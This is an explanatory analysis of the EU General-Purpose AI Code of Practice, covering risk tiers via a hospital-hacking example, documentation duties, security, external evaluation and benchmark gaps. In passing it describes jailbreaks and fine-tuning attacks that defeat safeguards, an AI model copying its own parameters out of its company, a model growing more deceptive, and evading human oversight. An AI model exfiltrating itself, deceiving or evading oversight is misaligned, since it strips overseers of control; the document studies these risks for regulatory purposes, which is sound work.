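**Test.** Engineers build 40 simulated hospital networks. The model has to break into each one from the internet and reach the file servers without human help. The engineers use a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. With plain instructions and one attempt per network, the model succeeds on 6 of the 40, or 15%. The engineers then give it common hacking tools, note-taking software, and ten attempts per network, and it succeeds on 14, or 35%. The company has to use the higher figure, because the gang could make the same improvements.

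To estimate the risk, experts judge from the results that unrestricted access to the model would raise the number of successful attacks from 10 to 25 a year. At €4 million each, the 15 extra attacks would cost €60 million a year. The company describes the harm to patients separately, in words.

**Tier.** Before the tests, the company had defined these tiers in its Framework:

| Tier | Networks the model breaks into | Condition for release |
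|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 20% to under 50% | Special cyber safeguards, and no more than €20 million of estimated extra damage a year |
| 3 | 50% or more | Access for vetted security teams only |

**Margin.** The company's previous model improved by 8 percentage points on a similar test in the six months after release, as users built better tools for it. The company therefore adds 10 points to the new model's score, bringing it to 45%, which is still in tier 2. But €60 million exceeds the tier's limit of €20 million, so the risk is not yet acceptable.

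**Safeguards and second round.** The company adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and identity checks for customers whose accounts scan other people's networks. It then asks 20 testers to each play the gang for a week. The safeguards stop 16 of them, or 80%. If they worked equally well against real gangs, 3 of the 15 extra attacks would remain, costing €12 million. As a safety margin, the company assumes that they will stop only 70%, which leaves 4.5 attacks, costing €18 million.

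**Decision.** This is below the limit, so the company releases the model. It records that its reasoning will no longer hold if someone publishes a reliable way around the filter, and it watches criminal forums for signs of this.

### How another honest provider could decide differently

A second company with the same model, test results and tiers could still refuse a general release. Forty networks is a small sample, so by a standard statistical method, 14 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 50%. If the second company starts from the top of that range and adds the same 10 points for later improvement, it gets 60%, which is in tier 3.

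The company might also be less confident about the safeguards. Once somebody finds a way around a filter and shares it, every gang can use it, so the testers' separate attempts may overstate how well the safeguards work. If the company assumes the safeguards will stop 60% of the extra attacks, 6 remain. They would cost €24 million, which is over the limit.

The estimate of 15 extra attacks is the weakest number in the example because it depends on expert judgment about how criminals will behave, which the test on simulated networks does not measure. If the experts had estimated 30, the first company's own margin would have left 9 attacks and €36 million of damage.

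The two companies could also disagree about the baseline. Suppose criminals can already download a free model that does nearly as well on the test. One company might count only the harm its own model adds, perhaps 3 attacks a year instead of 15, which would make its estimate €12 million before any safeguards. The Code tells providers to consider what other models can do, but does not specify whether to subtract the harm those models already make possible. Subtracting it gives a fair picture of what one release changes. But if every provider did so, each could justify releasing a model slightly more capable than the last one released, while the total risk kept rising.

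Under the Code, the company is the first to judge how much harm to hospitals is acceptable in return for a useful product. No test can show that €20 million of damage a year is acceptable and €24 million is not. The AI Office can ask why the company chose its figure, but it has no official figure to compare it with.

### The dispute over which risks count

The list of four risks was one of the most contested parts of the Code. Commenting on the first draft, CDT (2024) argued that the list favoured catastrophic risks whose likelihood, or even definition, was unclear, over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. *EU AI Act*, a submission from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, similarly warned that risks with better evidence might get too few resources.

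The third draft, of March 2025, sharpened the dispute. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, which also contained privacy, child sexual abuse material and risks to democratic processes (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, 2025). Only the four risks now in the final Code remained compulsory. Members of the Parliament and Council teams that had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said that voluntary assessment of such risks "was never the intention" of the political agreement.

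The drafters gave several reasons for the narrower list. One was to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and academics. The letter objected that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Existing practice is a sensible starting point for test methods, but it doesn't determine which risks the law covers.

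The drafters also argued that other laws deal better with risks to rights. In the third draft, they cited the Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (DSA) for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act for the largest digital companies. CDT found gaps in this protection. The DSA's duty to assess risks to rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information.

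The last of these gaps matters most because a small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can test the tool for bias but usually cannot retrain the model. If the model's developer doesn't look for the bias, these rules don't require anyone who could fix it at the source to do so.

The drafters' legal argument is more persuasive. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and many harms to rights do not need an advanced model. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute republished with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs called this condition the core of the definition. They urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier capabilities.

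Critics reply that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. They also argue that a model can pose a systemic risk because so many people use it, even if its abilities are ordinary. But under the definition, wide reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

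How much this condition excludes depends on what "specific" means. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) considers three readings. The strictest requires the whole category of risk to be unique to the most advanced models, which might exclude even cyberattacks, because older models can assist with them too. The loosest requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, which would include almost any harm from generating text. The paper favors a broader definition than the Act's, but concludes that the Act best fits an intermediate reading, in which a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.

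The intermediate reading explains why cyber offence is on the list, but it does not exclude all risks to rights. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who speak it. If that pattern holds for today's best models, this kind of discrimination could count as a systemic risk. Sexual images made without consent are a harder case for the critics, because people also make them with image models that are far from the frontier, as the paper on digital platforms points out. The harm is serious and widespread, but the Act's definition of systemic risk seems to leave much of it out, so the critics' objection here is more to the Act than to the Code.

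The requirement of an impact on the EU market raises a similar problem, because discrimination can do great harm without clearly affecting trade. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* recommends a broad reading, in which the EU market includes the fundamental rights that EU law protects within it. The Code repeats the Act's wording, so each provider has to choose its own interpretation.

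The final Code is a compromise. The four risks remain the only ones that every signatory must analyse in full, but the Code no longer includes the optional list. Providers must now consider risks to fundamental rights when they compile candidate risks, and any that qualify as systemic must go through the same analysis and acceptance decision as the other risks. The definition of harmful manipulation also mentions harm to fundamental rights, including exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

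*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video and technology, welcomes some of the changes as an important response to civil society's demands. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two MEPs who lead the European Parliament's working group on AI, also welcomed the compromise but worried about how it would work in practice. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* considers it uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will actually look at discrimination or false information.

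That doubt is reasonable, because a provider that finds a new systemic risk gives itself more work, and one that rules the risk out early avoids the testing that might have proved it wrong. The AI Office could reduce this problem without changing the Code, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of information the Office publishes about possible risks. If it published evidence that a certain kind of discrimination gets worse in the most capable models, signatories would have to consider that evidence when they compile their lists of risks. The European Commission also plans to review the Code at least every two years and could then propose adding to the four risks, though a risk outside the Act's definition would need new legislation.

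## What must the provider do, write down and hand over?

The Code of Practice requires a provider that signs it to record its risk assessment in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the provider's general approach to systemic risk, and the Model Report applies that Framework to one model and gives the reasons for releasing it. The AI Office receives both documents but does not approve them. The provider must also protect the model against misuse and theft, make particular people responsible for risk, and keep records that the AI Office can request.

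### The Safety and Security Framework

The Code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.) requires the provider to describe in its Framework, in broad terms, how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The provider must explain and justify its risk tiers and other acceptance criteria, outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, and specify when it will run its lighter tests. It must also state who is responsible for what and how it will update the Framework.

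The provider must also forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must state its assumptions. This could give the AI Office warning of a dangerous capability before any of the provider's models has it, although the Code attaches no consequence to a wrong forecast. The provider must also disclose in its Framework whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process.

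A Framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the necessary approvals inside the company. This must happen within four weeks of the provider's notification to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The provider must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Since the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, the AI Office should have the Framework within about seven weeks of the provider learning that a training run will pass the compute threshold. The model may still be months from completion at that point, but if release follows soon after notification, the AI Office may receive the Framework only a week before release.

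The provider must reassess its Framework every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. A serious incident or a safeguard that has become less effective could be such a reason. In the assessment, the provider must judge whether its procedures suit the models it expects to have within the next 12 months. It must also list any times it broke its own rules and explain why. If these suggest future breaches, it must plan how to prevent them.

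The Code requires the provider to send the AI Office the updated Framework, with a log of changes, but not the assessment behind it. If the provider has departed from its Framework, it must record this, but the AI Office may find out only if it asks.

Companies can start from an example Framework published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The example is based on the Code and was last updated in August 2025, and anyone may copy it.

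### The Model Report

The Model Report begins by describing the model, how the provider built it and how the provider expects people to use it. It must include or link to a specification of how the model should behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). OpenAI already publishes much of this in its Model Spec, which *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) cites as part of the company's work under the Code.

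The core of the report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. For the invented company in the hospital example, one such condition would be that someone publishes a way around its filter. The report then explains how the provider decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

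The evidence behind the decision includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks. The provider explains how testers ran and scored each test and how they drew out the model's abilities. It compares the risks with and without safeguards and describes the safeguards' limitations. It attaches any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, where confidentiality agreements allow. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and reports discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient training method.

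For each relevant test, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let the AI Office check, for instance, whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the ability or because a tool in the test was broken. But if a fault affected 10% of the runs, five random samples would reveal it only about 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should for tests that decide which tier a model is in.

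Comparing reports from different companies is harder. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that the current requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Providers use different methods, points of comparison and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot easily tell whether one model is riskier than another. The paper also finds little visibility into how companies escalate worrying results internally. A common format for the main tests would make models easier to compare without setting a level of acceptable risk.

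### When the AI Office gets the report, and when it gets a new one

The Model Report is due by the time the provider places the model on the market. The only redactions allowed are those that national security laws require of the provider. The AI Office has no set period in which to read the report before release. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the detailed test results. In the meantime, the provider must supply an interim report with its justification and any information about wider changes in risk.

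The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The grounds include the serious incidents and gains in capability that restart the risk assessment, as well as changes in how customers use the model. They also include progress in testing, since a better test may show that the original one understated the danger. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update. But if the reason for the update is a change the provider is making to the model, it must complete a full assessment and update the report before it releases the changed version.

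For its most capable models, the provider must also send an updated report at least every six months. The provider can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is also exempt. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm.

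The table brings together the Code's deadlines for documents, reviews and incident reports.

| What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm its Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the Framework or an update | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Reassess the Framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |
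| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release |
| Complete a delayed Model Report or update | Up to 15 business days late, with an interim report sent without delay |
| Update the Model Report when its justification weakens | Within a reasonable time, or before releasing a change the provider makes itself |
| Update the reports on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
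| Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Replace an earlier model that no longer qualifies as a safe point of comparison, or give up the exemptions based on it | Within six months |
| Check who has access to unreleased model parameters | At least every six months |
| Send a first report on a serious incident | Within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm or an infringement of fundamental-rights law |
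| Send further incident reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| Keep incident records | At least five years |
| Keep detailed model documentation | At least 10 years after release |

The five-day deadlines are weaker than they look, because they start only when the provider itself gives confirmation. A provider that takes two months to approve an update internally still meets the deadline if it sends it promptly afterwards. The only limits on that internal delay are the vaguer duties to act "without undue delay" or within a reasonable time.

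### Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour

Commitment 5 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout the model's life. They must be robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In jailbreaking, a user words requests so that the model ignores its restrictions. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove those restrictions.

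The Code gives examples, none of them compulsory. A provider can remove harmful material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor and filter its inputs and outputs. It can also open access in stages, starting with vetted users. OpenAI does something similar with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which is meant to help legitimate defenders use its models' cybersecurity capabilities while limiting misuse. Other examples, such as techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, are closer to research goals than to tools available today.

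Programmes for vetted users need their own assessment, because these users may get abilities that the provider withholds from the public version. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations have concentrated on standard public releases and covered trusted access less consistently. One safeguard can also make another less effective. The Code gives the example of training on samples of undesirable behaviour, which can make such behaviour harder to spot later. The provider must describe such limitations in the Model Report.

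### Security, and the attacker the provider must plan for

Commitment 6 requires the provider to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on, because anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without its filters and train away its refusals. The duty ends when the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

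The provider must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. It must include outside groups that do not work for a state. The Code describes an attack by such a group as roughly comparable to the work of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. The group starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, an industrial spy on the staff or a senior manager. The definition of insiders includes AI models, so the provider has to plan for a model that tries to copy its own parameters out of the company.

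Appendix 4 lists the defences. The provider keeps a register of every device and location that stores the parameters, encrypts the parameters, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. People who need access must pass background checks and use multi-factor authentication, and the provider limits how many have direct access. Models run in sandboxes, which restrict what the software inside them can reach. The provider checks training data for tampering and hires or assigns people to attack its defences. It can replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same objective if it justifies the change in the Model Report. It can also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

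Defending against an attacker with €1 million is a modest minimum for the most advanced models. These models cost so much to train that a rival or a foreign government could spend more than €1 million on stealing one and still save a great deal. The Code partly allows for this by adding "other expected threat actors" to the goal. A provider that expects attacks from a state intelligence service must include that service, but the provider itself judges whether to expect such attacks, and defending against them costs far more.

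### Who inside the company answers for risk

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A provider can arrange them to suit its structure, but the Code presumes that it complies with this measure if it allocates them as follows:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the heads of research and product. They manage the risk and delegate parts of it to the managers below them.
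- Support and monitoring goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who carries out risk assessments and must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the supervisory board on whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

The Code makes the head of product responsible for the risk, because they can change the product. But this person may have a bonus that depends on meeting a launch date, so the Code gives the monitoring to an executive without the same interest in the launch. Board members also hear from an auditor as well as from management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on much the same arrangement, with criteria for an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

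Not every company is structured this way. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), in *EU AI Act: GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, warned that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit may conflict with companies' existing processes and ideas of responsibility. For example, a laboratory whose head of research also leads its safety assessments would have to separate the two jobs or show that its own arrangement works as well.

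On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these rules. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because the Commission considers them most in need of clarification. The report interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. It then compares the rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries and sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

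Read literally, the rule could be satisfied by giving somebody the title of chief risk officer. If the rule must have practical effect, that officer also needs staff, information and enough computing power to test the company's claims. Measure 8.2 requires the board to oversee these resources. The report's legal weight is less clear. The Code commits signatories to interpreting the Code in line with AI Office guidance, but this report is presented as an answer to a research question. It also appeared more than a year after the Code, when signatories had already had to allocate these roles. Still, a provider that departs from the checklist would be wise to prepare an explanation.

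Measure 8.3 adds a duty to promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one can include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, yearly information about whistleblower protection, and no retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. These are examples, so a company can lack one without automatically breaching the Code.

### Records, and what the public can see

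Besides the two main documents, the provider keeps more detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its tests, its safety mitigations and, as far as the provider knows, how the model fits into AI systems. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and why it chose particular methods. It only has to send any of this to the AI Office if asked, and until then it can leave the records of decisions and methods scattered around the company. Waiting to gather them may create more work later, because it is hard to reconstruct a decision long after the people who made it have moved on. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

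Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the current rules hide an important kind of evidence. Providers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but the rules don't require them to disclose these choices as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For signatories the criticism goes a little too far, since the Model Report must explain how the company decided to proceed and the AI Office can demand records of key decisions. But the Code has no standard list of choices to record, so a company that stopped testing after three weeks because the launch was approaching might not regard this as a key decision.

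The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a provider to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it sets no deadline. The provider can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must include only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The AI Office gets the full justification, the random samples, the security details and the development plans, and must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

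Providers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological filter would help others do the same. The size of a safety margin or the score that separates two tiers is usually less sensitive, and outside researchers could use both to check a company's reasoning. Under the Code, the provider is the first to decide what to keep secret.

### Lighter treatment for smaller companies

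Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may put less detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They can assign oversight to a single board member instead of a committee. One executive must still support and monitor the risk work, but the text on smaller companies does not repeat the ban on that person also running research or product development. The board can review the arrangements periodically instead of having a separate audit function.

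Company size doesn't change the risk assessment or the deadlines. A start-up with 40 employees and a covered model has to analyse the same four risks as Google. This makes sense because the danger depends on the model, not the number of staff.

### What two signatories have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code and published frameworks that also address a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework, so the version the AI Office receives may contain more.

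The summary is most specific about risk tiers, defining three each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. A model reaches CBRN tier 2 if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create known biological or chemical threats. Because that date is fixed, the standard does not loosen as competitors release more dangerous models. For tier 1 of cyber offence, OpenAI compares the model with publicly available resources, which improve over time. As a form of safety margin, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

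OpenAI says that it sets performance levels in advance, but it does not specify which test scores put a model in a tier. The summary does not state which safeguards apply to each tier or estimate when models will reach the next tier. The full Framework must do both. The summary lists security measures such as encryption and background screening but does not specify which outside attackers they should stop.

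The summary has a more serious gap on harmful manipulation. The Code requires tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, but the summary sets out none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, because influence campaigns depend on how people use the model. That is plausible for detecting campaigns, but monitoring doesn't replace the analysis that the Code requires before release.

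The summary's wording on six-monthly updates is also looser than the Code's. OpenAI will decide every six months whether an update is needed, and will skip it if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. Under the Code, the exception applies only if capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed. A model that became more deceptive but not more capable would need a new report under the Code, but not necessarily under OpenAI's six-monthly rule. OpenAI's separate promise to update when something undermines its justification might cover this.

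The summary names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for oversight. It does not assign the other three responsibilities to named posts, and it leaves unclear what the board could do if it disagreed with the group's leadership about a release.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and presented it at the time as a response to the Californian law. In an overview last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes a tiered system that covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contains what the company considers best practice. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, at least as often as the Code's six-monthly updates. These reports explain its decisions to continue developing and releasing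 models, and it shares them with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic does not identify them in the overview as the Model Reports that the AI Office receives.

Anthropic describes how employees can raise concerns in more detail than OpenAI does in its summary. Anthropic has an emergency system, a general forum and an anonymous channel, with protection against retaliation. But the anonymous channel is for possible violations of the voluntary policy, and the overview does not mention whether staff can also use it to report a breach of the compliance framework. The overview also does not identify who holds the Code's four responsibilities.

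## How far is the provider's own assessment checked by anyone else?

The Code of Practice usually requires a provider that has signed it to let outsiders test a covered model before release, but the provider chooses the testers and decides what to do about their findings. The AI Office reads the results in the Model Report. It can also run its own evaluation of a model under Article 92 of the Act.

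### When outside evaluators must test a model

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires independent external evaluators to run tests for each systemic risk the provider has identified, in addition to the provider's own tests. Few teams have the skills to test for every risk, so a provider may need biologists for CBRN risks and security specialists for cyber offence.

An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not specify when payment for testing becomes financial dependence. A testing firm that earns 5% of its income from one AI developer would probably qualify, while one that earns 60% probably would not. The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and it must agree to protect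 any trade secrets it needs to see.

The provider must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, under the same rules that apply to its own test team. Where appropriate, the evaluators can examine the model's internal activity, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. Otherwise, the provider could collect the tests and train its next model to pass them.

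In its Model Report, the provider explains why it chose these evaluators and whether their findings influenced its decision. It can still release the model after an unfavourable report if it can justify this. It must also describe the access it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to describe it to the AI Office directly. The AI Office should prefer to hear from the evaluators, because they have no reason to overstate their access if, for example, they had only three days with a heavily filtered model.

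The Code also does not require a provider to use any particular evaluator, as long as a qualified one tests the model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

A provider may go ahead without external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A call of that length, followed by the 20 business days that are appropriate for most tests under the Code, takes eight weeks, so a company that starts looking a month before launch has probably started too late to use the exception. The exception is reasonable in a young field with few qualified testers, but the text does not distinguish between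 a shortage of evaluators and evaluators who turned down the provider's terms. The provider gives its reasons for using the exception in the Model Report, which it doesn't have to publish in full, so outsiders can't count how often providers use it.

Measure 3.5 adds a check after release. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It must also publish its criteria for choosing them. It must not retaliate against evaluators for their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, and it can normally delay publication of those findings by no more than 30 business days. The public is therefore more likely to see independent results, but only after people have started using the model.

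### The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models

A provider can skip external evaluation, both before and after release, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, this condition applies to each risk separately. If a new model is much better at programming but no better at biology, its provider might be able to skip external evaluation for CBRN risks but still need it for cyber offence.

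The provider begins by choosing a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the provider has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters.
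- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not have a materially different way to cause harm, and it must not score higher on benchmarks, apart from minor gains. These two conditions also apply to six-monthly updates. The benchmarks can be "light-weight" (standard sets of test questions or tasks that are quick to run). There must also be no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

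The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

A developer can realistically pass this test with a smaller, cheaper version of its own earlier model. So can a company whose model is over the compute threshold but well behind the frontier, if it can find a suitable reference model. A competitor's closed model will rarely be suitable, because the company cannot get its parameters. An older open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B is more promising, although the company may also need training details that Meta has not published. A developer's new flagship model will usually fail, at least for the risks tied to capabilities that have improved.

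This is a sensible way to use scarce testing time, but it has two weaknesses. First, models released before July 2025 can serve as references even though nobody has assessed them under the Code. Second, small gains can add up. Suppose a company releases five models, each scoring 2 points higher than the last on a hacking benchmark, and compares each only with the one before. The fifth model scores 10 points above the original reference, and no outsider has tested any of the five. The Code may already rule this out, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, but it does not specify whether an assessment without external evaluators counts as complete. The AI Office could settle this by accepting only reference models that outsiders have tested.

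### What "state of the art" means and who decides

The Code extends Article 55's "state of the art" standard for model evaluations to the Safety and Security Framework, elicitation, and the methods for modelling and estimating risk. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

Lawmakers chose a broad term because more specific rules might have been obsolete before they took effect. European standardisation bodies usually fill in the detail, but this can take years, as a policy brief from the think tank interface explains. The Code's drafters had eleven months, and they passed the same broad term on to the providers.

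Outsiders can observe best practice, meaning the methods that providers accept. The state of the art must go beyond these methods. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared an earlier draft of the Code with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures. It does not assess whether the companies comply, and a common practice may still be a poor one. Outsiders have no comparable way to look up the state of the art.

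*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine what counts as the state of the art. The memo is a legal and institutional argument that starts from the wording of the Code, takes its criteria from EU legal precedent, and draws on an October 2025 workshop with experts on AI and other high-risk fields. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

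The memo's main conclusion is that providers cannot decide alone what counts as the state of the art. If their acceptance defined both terms, "beyond best practice" would have no meaning. Anyone can therefore advance the state of the art, including academics and civil society groups, if their evidence is sound. Peer review or independent reproduction of the results could establish this. The memo proposes three criteria for a new method:

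- **Availability.** Providers can actually use the method. If full publication would be dangerous or would make the method less effective, partial disclosure may be enough.
- **Proportionality.** The method achieves a good balance between effectiveness and cost. Where risks are high or uncertain, more expensive methods may be justified.
- **Verifiability.** People other than the provider can check the claims made for it.

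Suppose one company tests hacking ability by giving a model ten attempts at each task, while another first trains the model on similar tasks. Under the memo's approach, the AI Office would look for reproducible evidence that the extra training reveals more ability and consider whether other providers could afford it. If the evidence was good and the cost reasonable, the extra training would become the standard, even if most companies preferred the cheaper method.

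The process would begin with a search for gaps in current methods. Researchers and companies would then submit evidence on how to fill them, and the AI Office would decide which methods meet the criteria, with help from the scientific panel where needed. The Future Society, the policy organisation that co-published the memo, recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge a method, create secure channels for submitting evidence, give the scientific panel a formal role in disputes, regularly consult existing networks of experts, and keep a register of state-of-the-art methods with restricted access to sensitive details.

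The argument from the Code's definitions is persuasive, and a register would give the AI Office something to compare a Model Report with. But peer review can take months, so a method may suit older models better than current ones by the time it is registered. The criteria can also conflict, because the most informative biological tests are often the ones that experts least want to publish, which makes them hard for outsiders to verify. The AI Office would probably have to rely on a small group of cleared experts for these tests.

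### What public benchmarks leave out

Under the Code, the results of quick tests determine whether a model counts as similarly safe and help determine how extensive later testing must be, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out. A provider therefore needs benchmarks that measure the relevant dangers.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether well-known public benchmarks do this. They reviewed the documents of five large developers and chose five benchmarks used in them, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

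The team then labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, using 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code. The final version of the Code has 14 and 10, because it adds the capability to seriously infringe fundamental rights and splits the misalignment propensity in two. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the team compared their labels with those of three language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched the experts' most closely, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model then labelled the whole collection.

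On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested for hallucination, the tendency to produce false statements, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, and none tested for collusion or conflict with other AI systems. Five questions concerned autonomy.

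Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four compulsory risks:

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
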